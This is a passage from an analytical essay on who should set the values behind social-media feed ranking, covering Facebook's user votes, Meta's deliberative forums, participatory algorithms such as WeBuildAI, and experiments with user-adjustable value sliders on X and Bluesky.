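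Shahid and colleagues collected interviewees' experiences but did not measure error rates, and several of the models the interviewees criticized are now many generations old. Today's models handle far more languages, which should help with errors like the sprout example. Better grammar won't settle cases where speakers disagree about what a word means. In one Swahili startup founder's region, "mathikkalla" means "I could not recognize you", while elsewhere it means to neglect someone. Training on a single label per post forces the developer to pick one region's reading.

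In languages where the classifier detects almost nothing, the platform's stated values have almost no effect on the ranking, and posts are ranked mainly by predicted comments and likes. The company may have adopted a strict worldwide standard against abuse and still rank posts in Quechua mainly by engagement.

Platforms can also fail by removing too much. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. In about 60% of the judgements, the annotator disagreed with how Facebook had applied its rules, finding that the post broke none of them. In 71%, the annotator thought the post needed no moderation. So in at least 11% of judgements, the annotator disagreed with the rule itself, thinking that the post broke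 it but should stay up.

The sample is biased because users chose which deleted posts to send in and were more likely to send ones they thought Facebook had wrongly deleted. Magdy and colleagues also had no Israeli or Western annotators for comparison, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement is cultural. It does show that people understand the rules differently even when the same rules are published worldwide.

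### When the majority is known

Even a company that knew exactly what most people in each country wanted would have to decide whether to act on those preferences. Researchers have already debated this question for driverless cars. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, website visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a car with failed brakes should kill. Participants nearly everywhere preferred to save more people over fewer, and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied by region. Many also preferred to save an executive over a homeless person.

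Few people would want a car to act on that last preference, no matter how many players shared it. The game may also have exaggerated it. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray showed in 2020 that when people could choose to treat the possible victims equally, most did. The players were also volunteers, and disproportionately young men. Awad and colleagues argued that officials who depart from public opinion should know they are doing so and be ready to explain why, but they did not claim that the public's answers should settle the ethics.

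A platform could easily repeat the mistake in its feed if it set ranking weights in proportion to public support. South Africans were somewhat less likely to want the hateful post removed when it attacked someone's sexual orientation. The feed would therefore give gay South Africans less protection from abuse than it gives women, only because fewer people object to abuse aimed at them.

The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* argues that public opinion should matter because the public elects governments and uses the platforms every day, but that it should not dictate regulation by itself. If 81% of Brazilians want a post removed and a company in California leaves it up in Brazil, the company owes them an explanation. Brazilians might even accept a good one, but the survey can't show whether they would, because its respondents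 answered alone, within minutes, and heard no argument from anyone who disagreed with them.

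## Trials in which groups of users or citizens decide together

A company can go beyond surveys by letting users vote on its rules, or by bringing a sample of them together to hear evidence and debate before they answer. Facebook, now Meta, has done both, but not to set the weights that rank posts in its feed.

### Facebook's votes on its own rules

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information for advertising after they left the site. Users protested, and the company backed down and promised them a say over future changes. *A Democracy called Facebook?*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes the process. Facebook published each proposal and normally accepted comments for thirty days. If a proposal drew 7,000 comments, users had a week to vote on it. The result bound the company only if at least 30% of active users voted.

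Facebook made twelve proposals between 2009 and 2012 and held three votes.

| Vote | People voting | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | 74% in favour | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% against | Adopted the changes anyway |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% against | Adopted the changes and ended voting |

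Facebook's first vote needed about 60 million voters, roughly 100 times as many as took part, the Associated Press (2009) reported. Facebook decided to ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In two votes in 2012, almost nine in ten voters rejected its proposals, and Facebook applied the threshold both times, so it followed the voters only when they agreed with it.

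The last proposal combined new message filters, the use of Instagram data in Facebook profiles, and the end of voting. Users had to accept or reject it as a whole, so those who wanted the filters but also wanted to keep voting had no suitable option.

In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) defended the outcome on Facebook's behalf. He said the company had told users about the vote by email and in their feeds, and fewer than 1% of a billion people had responded. He thought comments were a better form of participation than voting, and said they had led to some clarifications. But Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from the period and found many complaints about poor notice. Some users had discovered the email in a spam folder after the vote was over. Facebook knew from a 2010 experiment on 61 million of its users that messages on the site could raise turnout in an American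 election, but it didn't use the same methods for its own votes.

By the end, the threshold required 318 million people to vote on a privacy policy. Better notice would have helped, but probably not enough to reach that number. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* had already called the first vote "democracy theatre".

The problem was mainly who voted, not how many. The voters were people who had noticed the vote and cared about it, and nobody can tell how well they represented the rest of Facebook's users. A random sample of the same size, 668,872 people, would have measured the opinion of all billion users to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Even a random sample of a thousand would have been more informative than the vote, and Facebook could have given a thousand people time to study the question.

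### How a deliberative forum works

Governments have used deliberative forums, including citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls, for decades. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) gives the example of Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum.

The organizers first invite a random sample of the population. From those who accept, they draw a panel by lottery, with quotas so that it resembles the public in age, sex, education, region and so on. Because the quotas overlap, deciding whether any group of volunteers can satisfy all of them is an NP-complete problem, which means no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every large case.

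Members then read or watch a briefing that sets out the arguments on each side. They discuss the proposals in small groups (eight to ten people in Meta's forums) and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. A moderator, or software in Meta's case, keeps talkative members from dominating. After one or more further rounds, members give their final views. Members of a citizens' assembly usually vote on joint recommendations, while those in a deliberative poll privately fill in the same questionnaire as at the start and don't need to reach agreement.

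The better deliberative polls also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate. Suppose support for a proposal rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 54% in the control group. Deliberation then explains about 8 points of the rise. The other 4 may come from events in the news or from answering the question twice.

According to the research summarized in *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), such groups deliberate well, can overcome polarization and are hard for elites to manipulate through framing. Most of that evidence comes from forums within one country or region, whose members share a government. It is less clear how well the method works for a company with users in nearly every country.

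### Meta's Community Forums

Meta lists five forums since 2022. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab was its partner for the last four.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | Misleading posts about climate change |
| December 2022 | 32 countries | More than 6,300 | Bullying in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for AI chatbots |
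| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Personalized AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Uses of AI agents |

Only the first of these trials dealt directly with ranking posts in a feed. Meta and a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, ran three online assemblies on climate posts that may mislead people but contain no false claim for a fact-checker to refute. Participants met for three days, heard from experts and voted on four options. Meta could inform users, for example with a label, reduce the posts' spread by downranking them or making them harder to share, ban them, or do nothing.

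All three assemblies put informing users first. Participants generally opposed downranking dubious content, because they thought it would reduce discussion of the subject. It is hard to know how much weight to give these results. The consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, published no vote counts, and it had earlier reported agreement that Meta should act "to curb the spread" of such posts, which sounds more like the option that participants disliked. *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*, in Platformer, reports that Meta wouldn't say at the time what the groups had decided. The consultancy also conceded that it hadn't told participants how well each option was likely to work.

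Participants were also not asked how the existing feed should rank posts, including whether starting a quarrel should raise a post so much. They could add a penalty for misleading posts or leave them where they were, but Meta's weights for comments and reactions would still determine the position of any post they left alone. A post that was at the top of the feed because it had started a quarrel would stay there with a label on it.

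Meta said it had used the lessons in several projects, including a tool that lets people search for trusted climate information and link to it in a comment thread. The tool is consistent with the vote, but Meta already ran a climate information centre and might well have chosen the same approach without consulting anyone.

Participants in the much larger forum on virtual reality deliberated in 23 languages on 56 proposals, mostly about what Meta should do in members-only spaces, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. The share who wanted spaces with repeated bullying to be less visible to users rose from 53% to 63%, and the share who wanted the creators of those spaces to take a moderation course rose from 67% to 78%. Support for removing such spaces rose only from 39% to 43%.

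Making a space less visible is a kind of downranking, so people accepted downranking for bullying even though the climate assemblies had rejected it for misleading opinions. The two forums had different participants and concerned different products, but the contrast makes sense because many people would distinguish between hiding a place where users get hurt and hiding a view they might want to argue with. A survey question about "harmful content" in general would not capture that distinction.

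The 2023 forum on chatbots produced the evidence most relevant to differences between cultures. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report how many participants approved of each proposal about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on. After deliberation the figures were:

| A chatbot should draw on the views of the user's national organizations… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
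|---|---|---|---|---|
| regardless of their record on human rights or marginalized groups | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| unless those views conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalize some groups | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |

Most participants therefore supported local standards above a minimum of basic rights, much like what some philosophers and lawyers recommend, though they did not have to decide which rights the minimum should include. A less predictable result came from Brazil, where 77% wanted chatbots to draw on perspectives from the country that created them, which for most chatbots Brazilians use would be the United States.

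Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* found that American and Indian participants both preferred AI agents tailored to their culture over standardized ones. But they wanted to tell the agent about their culture themselves rather than have it guess from their location or language. If people feel the same way about feeds, they would want rankings tailored to their culture, but based on what they tell the platform rather than on a default for their country.

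### What Meta did with the answers

*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinions shifted by as much as 20.5% on some questions in the 2023 forum. The effect on Meta is harder to measure. Meta gives one example of the virtual reality forum's influence, "mute assist", which automatically detects speech in public worlds, although the forum's core question was about members-only spaces. Meta also says that participants in the chatbot forum influenced user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default personality.

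These are the company's own accounts, and a company that consults people on 38 proposals can nearly always find some support for what it does next. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should use past conversations if users know about it. Between 74% and 84% of participants in each country favoured this, but majorities of 57% to 65% also wanted chatbots to prioritize standardized responses that don't rely on users' data, which Meta doesn't mention. A better test would be a product change that Meta made against its commercial interest because a forum asked for it, but Meta hasn't identified one.

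The forums have moved on to subjects other than social media posts. In a further forum, 550 Americans and Indians discussed AI-powered wearable devices such as smart glasses, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. It makes sense to consult people before a product is finished, when it is easier to change. But the feed already affects billions of people, and none of the guiding questions in Meta's list mentions the feed's ranking weights.

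### WeBuildAI: a ranking built by the people it affects

The fullest example of people building a ranking rule together is the food-donation scheme mentioned at the start. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decides which organization receives each donation of surplus food. Sending it to the nearest one saves the volunteer driver time, but a more distant one may serve poorer people. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers design an algorithm to make this trade-off.

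The charity couldn't assemble 23 people every time a supermarket had food to donate, so each participant built a model to vote in their place. To train it, participants compared possible recipients and chose which should get the donation. The program estimated from these choices how much weight each person gave to factors such as distance and poverty. When a donation came in, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings into recommendations.

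In a hypothetical example with three models and three food banks, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0.

| | Nearby, better-off area | Middle distance, poor area | Far away, poorest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient's model | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Employee's model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The middle food bank wins, though only one model ranks it first. If the recipient's model counted three times, the farthest food bank would win by 7 points to 6. So even when everybody builds a model, someone still has to decide how much each group's vote should count.

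Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also concluded that their participation made the process fairer and improved how the algorithm distributed food. This is good evidence that ordinary people can state a moral trade-off precisely enough for a computer to apply it, which Meta never asked participants in its forums to do.

The method would partly suit a feed, because people can't meet to discuss each post there either. A platform could train models on the judgements of several thousand randomly chosen users and use those models to rank everyone's candidate posts, which would be a more representative version of what Tournesol does with volunteers. But the food scheme was a much easier case. Its participants all wanted surplus food to reach people who needed it, while users of a global feed disagree about what the feed is for. Distance and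 poverty are also fairly easy to measure. A model that votes on posts would need a classifier to identify insulting or tolerant ones, and users might disagree with the classifier's labels more than with one another. A group of 23 people can also represent a local charity's donors and drivers, but it can't represent a country such as Nigeria.

### Platform democracy and proposals for the feed

The technologist Aviv Ovadya wants to give forums like Meta's real power over platforms, an idea he calls platform democracy. He argues that chief executives have no mandate to make rules for public debate, that governments may use the power against their opponents, and that open votes attract either the best-organized people or hardly anyone. In his view, an assembly chosen by lottery can represent the people affected, across borders if necessary, and has time to learn about the problem. In *Meta Ran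 a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* (Ovadya, 2023), he presented the virtual reality forum as a sign of how far this approach could go. Participants had spent many hours in discussion and heard from experts outside Meta, and 82% would recommend the method to the company for future decisions.

Ovadya is right that the forum was feasible, which was not obvious beforehand. But Meta has so far only asked assemblies for advice, so their ability to govern is untested.

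In October 2026, Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues proposed two more direct ways for users to shape a feed together in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, but they have tested neither. The first is a daily algorithm ballot. Users would open the app to one question about what to prioritize that day, such as local news or calmer conversation. The platform would add up the answers and adjust everyone's feed for 24 hours, while still considering whom each person follows. In one of their illustrations, local news gets a 30% boost and viral posts a 20% cut. If a report on the town council scored 3 and a viral clip scored 4, the vote would change the scores to 3.9 and 3.2, ranking the report above the clip.

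A one-tap ballot takes much less effort than Facebook's votes did, and users would see the effect the same day. Cheng and colleagues expect problems with low participation, manipulation and lost engagement, and suggest restricting the vote to verified accounts and keeping some personalized content. They pay less attention to who votes together. They would count the answers by time zone, so Berlin and Lagos would vote together for half the year. A stable majority could also outvote the same minority every morning. And unlike members of an assembly, voters would have no time to hear arguments against their first reaction.

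Their second proposal lets a community curate a feed according to its shared values, publish it with a mission statement and invite others to subscribe. Unlike in a Facebook group, the posts needn't come from members. Bluesky users can already subscribe to feeds that other people have built, so that part is practical. The community's decision-making is untested, and one person may still choose all the posts, whatever the mission statement says.

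*Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025) proposes something closer to a national standard, in which representative samples of citizens would rate news for its public value and the ratings would determine what recommender systems make prominent. This too is only a plan so far. It resembles Facebook's survey about trusted publishers, but respondents would judge what the public ought to see instead of saying whom they believe. Some respondents will take little interest in the news, and others will give the answers they think a good citizen would give.

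### Objections to deciding this way

Selection by lottery solves the turnout problem only if the people who accept the invitation resemble those who don't. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 eventually did. Chang and colleagues consider the sample highly representative, and YouGov weighted it by age, gender and education. Yet 59.5% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas Pew Research Center found in July 2023 that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT. The difference in wording can't explain much of that gap. Comparing participants with the control group can't show how interested people differ from everyone else, because the control group's members had also said they were interested.

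People may also drop out later. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) reports that in a related deliberation, only 271 of 570 people in the two groups completed the final survey. Assemblies on social media probably also attract people who are already unhappy with it. The Tyee (2026) describes a member of a Canadian assembly on online expression, a software developer bothered by the outrage and misinformation on social media, whose husband urged her to accept the invitation because she was always complaining. Organizers can reduce this bias by paying people and providing childcare and internet access. Even a somewhat skewed panel is likely to be more representative than the 0.06% who voted in 2012.

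Control of the agenda is a more serious problem, because a company can accept every answer and still get its way by choosing the questions. Meta picked the countries for the 2023 forum, and it looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad. The trade-off between engagement and harm in the feed seems to meet all three criteria. The evidence that forums resist elite framing is only partly reassuring, since it concerns how people answer a question, not whether the question is asked. An assembly could choose its own topics instead. East Belgium has a permanent citizens' council that sets the agenda, and a platform could set up something similar.

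Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions", but Meta says only that the results inform its products and policies, so they amount to advice. A company has some reason for caution, since a panel might ask for something illegal or technically impossible. But Meta could still promise to follow a panel's decision on one well-defined question, just as it follows the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts. For example, a panel could decide how many visits Facebook should be willing to lose for a given reduction in posts that users consider bad for the world. Engineers would then adjust the ranking weights within that limit. The panel wouldn't need to understand the code, and if Meta published the results, outsiders could check whether it had kept its promise.

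Tech Policy Press' *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta* goes further and calls for a "Users' Republic of Meta". A republic made up only of users would leave out people who don't use a feed but are still affected by it. The virtual reality forum represented social media users, but the chatbot forum recruited from the general adult population, so including non-users is practical. Teenagers are harder to include, and neither a republic of users nor a national assembly of adults would automatically represent them.

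The number of languages a trial can cover depends partly on its budget. The campaign that got users past the 7,000-comment mark in 2012 had a website only in English and German, whereas ten years later Meta could pay for deliberation in 23 languages. But translation alone doesn't create a common discussion. The 2023 forum was four separate national forums, so no Brazilian had to justify an opinion to a German. Separate forums are enough for choosing national defaults, but in a dispute like the one over the religious cartoon, the artist's side and the believers in the other country would need to hear each other. Mixed groups with live translation would be a more relevant test for such disputes.

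Authoritarian governments pose the hardest problem. The virtual reality sample was meant to represent the world's social media users, but it left out China, its largest gap. The 2024 forum did include Saudi Arabia, whose courts have imposed long prison sentences for critical posts. People there can probably discuss AI agents fairly freely, but a careful participant would say very little on a video call about whether a feed should promote criticism of the king. A private questionnaire at the end would help only those who trusted that it was private. If such countries were left out, foreigners would set the standard for them, but including them could let a government present answers given out of fear as its people's considered judgement. A company eager to stay in the market might find that convenient. Meta could hold separate forums for people who have left those countries, but exiles often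 want different things from those who stayed.

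## Experiments in which each user sets the values of their own feed

If each user could set the moral standard of their own feed, nobody would have to win a vote or speak for a whole country. Researchers have recently tested this idea, mostly by reordering posts in people's real X feeds. The technology works fairly well, but there is much less evidence about whether people would keep using it.

### A feed ranked by 19 values

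The feed that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built uses the 19 values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, caring and achievement. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post, including its images and links, and rates how strongly it supports each value, where 0 means not at all, 1 means slightly and 6 means strongly. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The program multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. Engagement feeds combine predicted likes and comments in a similar way, but this feed doesn't include them in the score. Posts with the highest scores go to the top, and posts that tie keep the order they had in X's feed.

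The paper illustrates this with two users. Jeanne gives a weight of 1 to values such as caring, dependability and equality, and −1 to values such as achievement, power and wealth. Jeff does the opposite. A post rated 6 for caring and 0 for every other value scores 6 for Jeanne and −6 for Jeff, so it goes to the top of her feed and the bottom of his. The table applies their weights on those six values to four real posts, using the ratings printed in the paper.

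| Post | Ratings that count | Jeanne | Jeff | Jeanne, with achievement at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of research on women's health | Caring 4, dependability 5, equality 5 | 14 | −14 | 14 |
| Rumour about a candidate's running mate | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tour of Tesla's new supercomputer | Achievement 5 | −5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Amazon executive on how he won promotions | Achievement 6, power 3 | −9 | 9 | 0 |

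The last column shows the ranking if Jeanne raises the weight on achievement to hear about her colleagues' successes. The post about the supercomputer moves up to second place, although it has nothing to do with her colleagues, because the model rates only a post's content and not its author.

Another limitation is that the scale gives a 0 both to posts that have nothing to do with a value and to posts that attack it. The religious cartoon and a recipe would both get 0 for tradition. A believer who sets tradition to 1 will see more prayers, but that slider can't push the cartoon below the recipe.

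Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked the classifier on about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. On average, the model's rating was 0.95 points from the mean of the human ratings, while one person's rating was 1.07 points from the mean of the others. The model did at least as well as a single person on 16 of the 19 values. (The paper's text lists pleasure as one of the three exceptions, but its detailed results show the model ahead on pleasure and behind on personal security.) This only shows that the model comes close to the average rating. People disagreed most about caring, so the slider may bring up the wrong posts for a user with an unusual idea of caring.

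### Whether people recognized their own settings

In the first study, 141 Americans answered a 57-question survey about their values and let a browser extension collect posts from their "For You" feed on X. The program ranked up to about 270 of these posts by one value that the person held strongly. Participants then saw the top 20 posts from this ranking beside the top 20 in X's order, without labels, and said which feed reflected the value more. They did this for four different values.

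Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected by guessing. More than a third were right all four times, compared with about 6% expected by guessing. Some values were much easier to recognize than others. People picked out the caring feed 89.7% of the time, but the feed ranked for not upsetting others only 47.1% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some of Schwartz's ideas are hard to explain to people new to them, and that X's ranking may already favour values such as independence and novelty, which leaves less of a difference to notice.

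In the second study, 250 other Americans set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move at most one, two, three, four, five or all 19 sliders. They then tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings from feeds of new posts. People who had changed one value succeeded in 72.6% of trials, and people who had changed more than one in 61.5%. Among those who had changed more than one, the number of values changed made no significant difference.

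These percentages overstate how often people recognized their feed, because a person who sees no difference will still guess right half the time. If everyone who failed to recognize their feed guessed, people who had changed one value recognized it in about 45% of trials, and those who had changed several in about 23%. The comparison with X's own ranking was hard, possibly because that ranking already contains a little of what users asked for. When the team replaced X's order with a random shuffle for another 69 people, those with all 19 sliders chose correctly 69.4% of the time.

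Both studies measured whether participants could recognize a feed ranked by particular values, not whether they were satisfied with it. A person can correctly identify the feed ranked by humility and still find it dull. Each participant also used the system only once, so the studies can't show whether anyone would choose the system over X's feed after a month.

People also may not want their feeds to reflect the values they live by. Among the 47 participants who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between a person's settings and their survey answers was 0.39, which is moderate. Another 13 people explained their choices aloud as they made them. One cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down because on Twitter "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Another raised the achievement slider to get more posts about AI. A feed based on a values questionnaire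 would not have matched what either of them wanted.

### How the new feeds differed from X's

The order of posts in the feeds those 47 people made was almost unrelated to X's order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.06. Ignoring ties, about 53% of pairs of posts stayed in the same order and 47% swapped.

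The paper concludes that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That conclusion is too strong, because a random shuffle would also produce a tau of about 0. The tau shows that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but it doesn't show that people were better off.

The same data help test critics' claim that engagement ranking favours enjoyment and stimulation. The team added up each value's ratings over the top 20 posts in X's order, counting a post in third place half as much as one in first. Pleasure and novelty had the highest scores, 8.86 and 7.13 out of a maximum of about 42. Values that Schwartz classes as personal averaged 4.14, and social ones averaged 1.55.

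So the critics are right about what these feeds contained. It is less certain that the ranking was responsible, because people may simply post a lot of jokes and surprises. All the posts came from X's algorithmic feed, and isolating the algorithm's effect would require comparing that feed with a chronological one, as the best-known audit of Twitter did. When users set the weights, caring, equality and related values gained the most, while achievement and power gained much less.

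Everyone in these studies lived in the United States. Schwartz's values plausibly apply across many cultures, but nobody has shown that a user in Jakarta would agree with what GPT-4o classifies as tradition or humility.

### What people say they want and what they click on

Sliders record stated preferences (what people say they want to see), while engagement ranking follows revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want). *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the two among Americans aged 18 to 24.

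Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They reacted about as often to posts from low-quality sources as to posts from high-quality ones, but gave significantly more coins to the high-quality ones. The team judged quality partly by how NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, scored each source's reliability.

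The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out people who didn't have one and interviewed 20 who did. Their threshold for a gap was also low. They counted one if somebody reacted to a low-quality post and then gave posts of that type one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so a person who gave gossip one coin hadn't clearly rejected it.

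In the interviews, participants designed a news feed for an imaginary person of about their age: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. They chose from 15 posts and explained their decisions. Most put accuracy and a balance of views first. Their feeds were less similar to a feed ordered by total engagement than random orderings were. But four of the 20 participants produced feeds close to the engagement ordering. Two did so on purpose, because they imagined themselves as the company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable, and more controls won't fix that problem.

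Because the young people were choosing for somebody else, these feeds are better evidence of what they think a feed should do than of what they would choose for themselves. They acted rather like editors, and some worked hard to keep their own politics out of the feeds.

Neither what users ask for nor what they click on is simply their true preference. Narayanan's engineer could argue that users give up nothing when they assign coins, and that people who ask for science and then read gossip show which they prefer. But one participant liked a single conspiracy post and then received a flood of them, and one like should not be treated as a request for that. It is also consistent to eat biscuits whenever they are in the house and to ask your family not to buy any. A user who sets a slider is making a similar request, and a feed that overrides it after a few clicks ignores the more considered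 of the two choices.

### Seventy-eight values instead of 19

Schwartz's list leaves out things people care about in a feed, such as humour and the absence of spam. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds a larger library of values from six existing lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, the catalogue by Stray and colleagues, and studies of what users value on Reddit and Weibo. Its browser extension uses the same kind of weighted sum to reorder the X feed in five to ten seconds.

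The six lists contained 145 values. The team removed those that a model couldn't judge from a single post, which left 111, and then merged values that usually appeared in the same posts, which left 78. In the first step, they removed "diversity of content" because diversity is a property of a whole feed. The inability to judge diversity is a weakness of any system that scores posts one at a time, given that balance was among the values Kim's participants mentioned most.

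Ten of the 12 people interviewed about Alexandria preferred the full library to a single list. In an experiment, 257 people then reordered their feeds for ten minutes, using either all 78 values in the library or one of the six lists. Those with the full library used about 38 of the 78 values on average. Wisdom, usefulness and cheerfulness were popular, and most people who adjusted spam turned it down. Almost a third of the participants adjusted even the least used value, which is decent evidence that a short list would leave many people out.

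The longer list also changed what people appeared to care about. When "equality" was on a short list, participants gave it an average weight of 0.50. The average was 0.07 when all 78 values were available, perhaps because participants could choose compassion or broad-mindedness instead. Whoever writes the list therefore influences the result. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the five values that everyone with the full library saw first. One of the five, "knowledge, informativeness", became the most used value. Some participants with a short list asked for values that even the full library lacked, such as accumulating great wealth, queerness and "cultural values".

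### Feeds that people can already adjust

MySky, a feed on Bluesky, has the most complete set of controls outside the laboratory. It comes from a research project at Berkeley and Georgetown by Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, who study online platforms. It had more than 60,000 daily users by late August 2026, according to Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*.

MySky lets users change each stage of the ranking. A screenshot published by DiResta and Kramer shows 30% of the candidate posts coming from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from familiar authors and topics, and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. Other settings reduce repetition of the same author or topic, and a panel shows why each post appeared.

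The main moral choice is between a score that predicts engagement and one that estimates how constructive a post is. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes constructive posts as showing reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect or a real attempt to communicate across differences. Angry posts can still count as constructive. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) distinguishes conflict that helps people relate to each other from conflict that only produces more reactions.

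The two scores have equal weight by default. Suppose the insulting joke gets 0.8 for engagement and 0.1 for constructiveness, and the neighbour's appeal gets 0.4 and 0.6. With both weights at 0.5, the appeal ranks higher, at 0.50 to 0.45. If the user lowers the weight on constructiveness to 0.3 and leaves engagement at 0.5, the joke ranks higher, at 0.43 to 0.38. Users can change the weights, but Stray and DiResta chose the defaults and decided what "constructive" means. DiResta and Kramer acknowledge that no algorithm is free of values, and Stray invites other builders to copy the code and design something different in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (2026).

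MySky is third-party software, or middleware. Bluesky's open technology lets anyone publish a feed, and there are now thousands. Bluesky also has a tool, Attie, that builds a feed from a typed description (*Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*). Running a modern recommender system is harder than publishing a feed. Running all of MySky's software independently would cost a developer thousands of dollars a month, though the project offers a shared service to avoid this.

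Some users who get a choice pick a revealed-preference feed, which infers what they want from their behaviour, rather than an explicit value. For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* describes a feed with more than 50,000 likes that finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they liked. The engineer who trusts behaviour can fairly cite its popularity in support of his view. Still, a like is more deliberate than a few extra seconds of watching, and people who subscribe to this feed have alternatives.

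### Meta's plain-language controls

The largest experiment of this kind is on Facebook, where the "Your Algorithm" controls already let users add or remove topics from a list of interests that the system had guessed. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 the company extended these controls so that users can also type what they want to see more or less of. After someone taps "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about the post. The company says the feed responds immediately.

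Meta combines a user's typed requests with its existing ranking signals (Trattner 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*). When a user adds an interest, the system gives it extra weight for a limited period (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*).

Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, asks what happens when a person's later behaviour conflicts with the instruction. He imagines someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness. Suppose the reader asks for fewer of them and the system takes 2 points off each one. If watching a few videos about the illness to the end then adds 3 points to the predictions, the posts will return even though the reader never withdrew the request.

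His remedy is to separate corrections from hints. A feed could treat "show less" as a hint and go on learning, but if a user pauses a topic for a month, the pause should last a month whatever they click on. Bits of Freedom won a similar complaint in Amsterdam against Facebook, which kept returning people to a feed they had rejected. The pause would be fairly easy to audit, because a researcher could pause a topic and count how often it reappeared.

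Facebook's list mainly covers topics, while sliders let users adjust for values. The difference matters more for politics than for gardening, because a user who removes politics loses thoughtful posts along with cruel ones, whereas a user who turns down cruelty can keep the political arguments. A text box could in principle accept either request, but the classifier behind it would still have to recognize cruelty.

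### Whether individual choice settles whose values count

There is a strong moral case for letting users choose the values of their own feeds. It respects their autonomy and accommodates the finding that values vary more within countries than between them. No company has to decide what Nigerians want, and a secular teenager in a religious family can have a different feed from her parents. Participants in Meta's forum on AI agents similarly preferred telling an agent about their culture to having it guess.

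Middleware strengthens the case because people who don't want to adjust 19 sliders could subscribe to a feed run by a newspaper, church or trade union they trust. The believers and the artist's fans could choose different feeds without needing the company to agree with them about satire.

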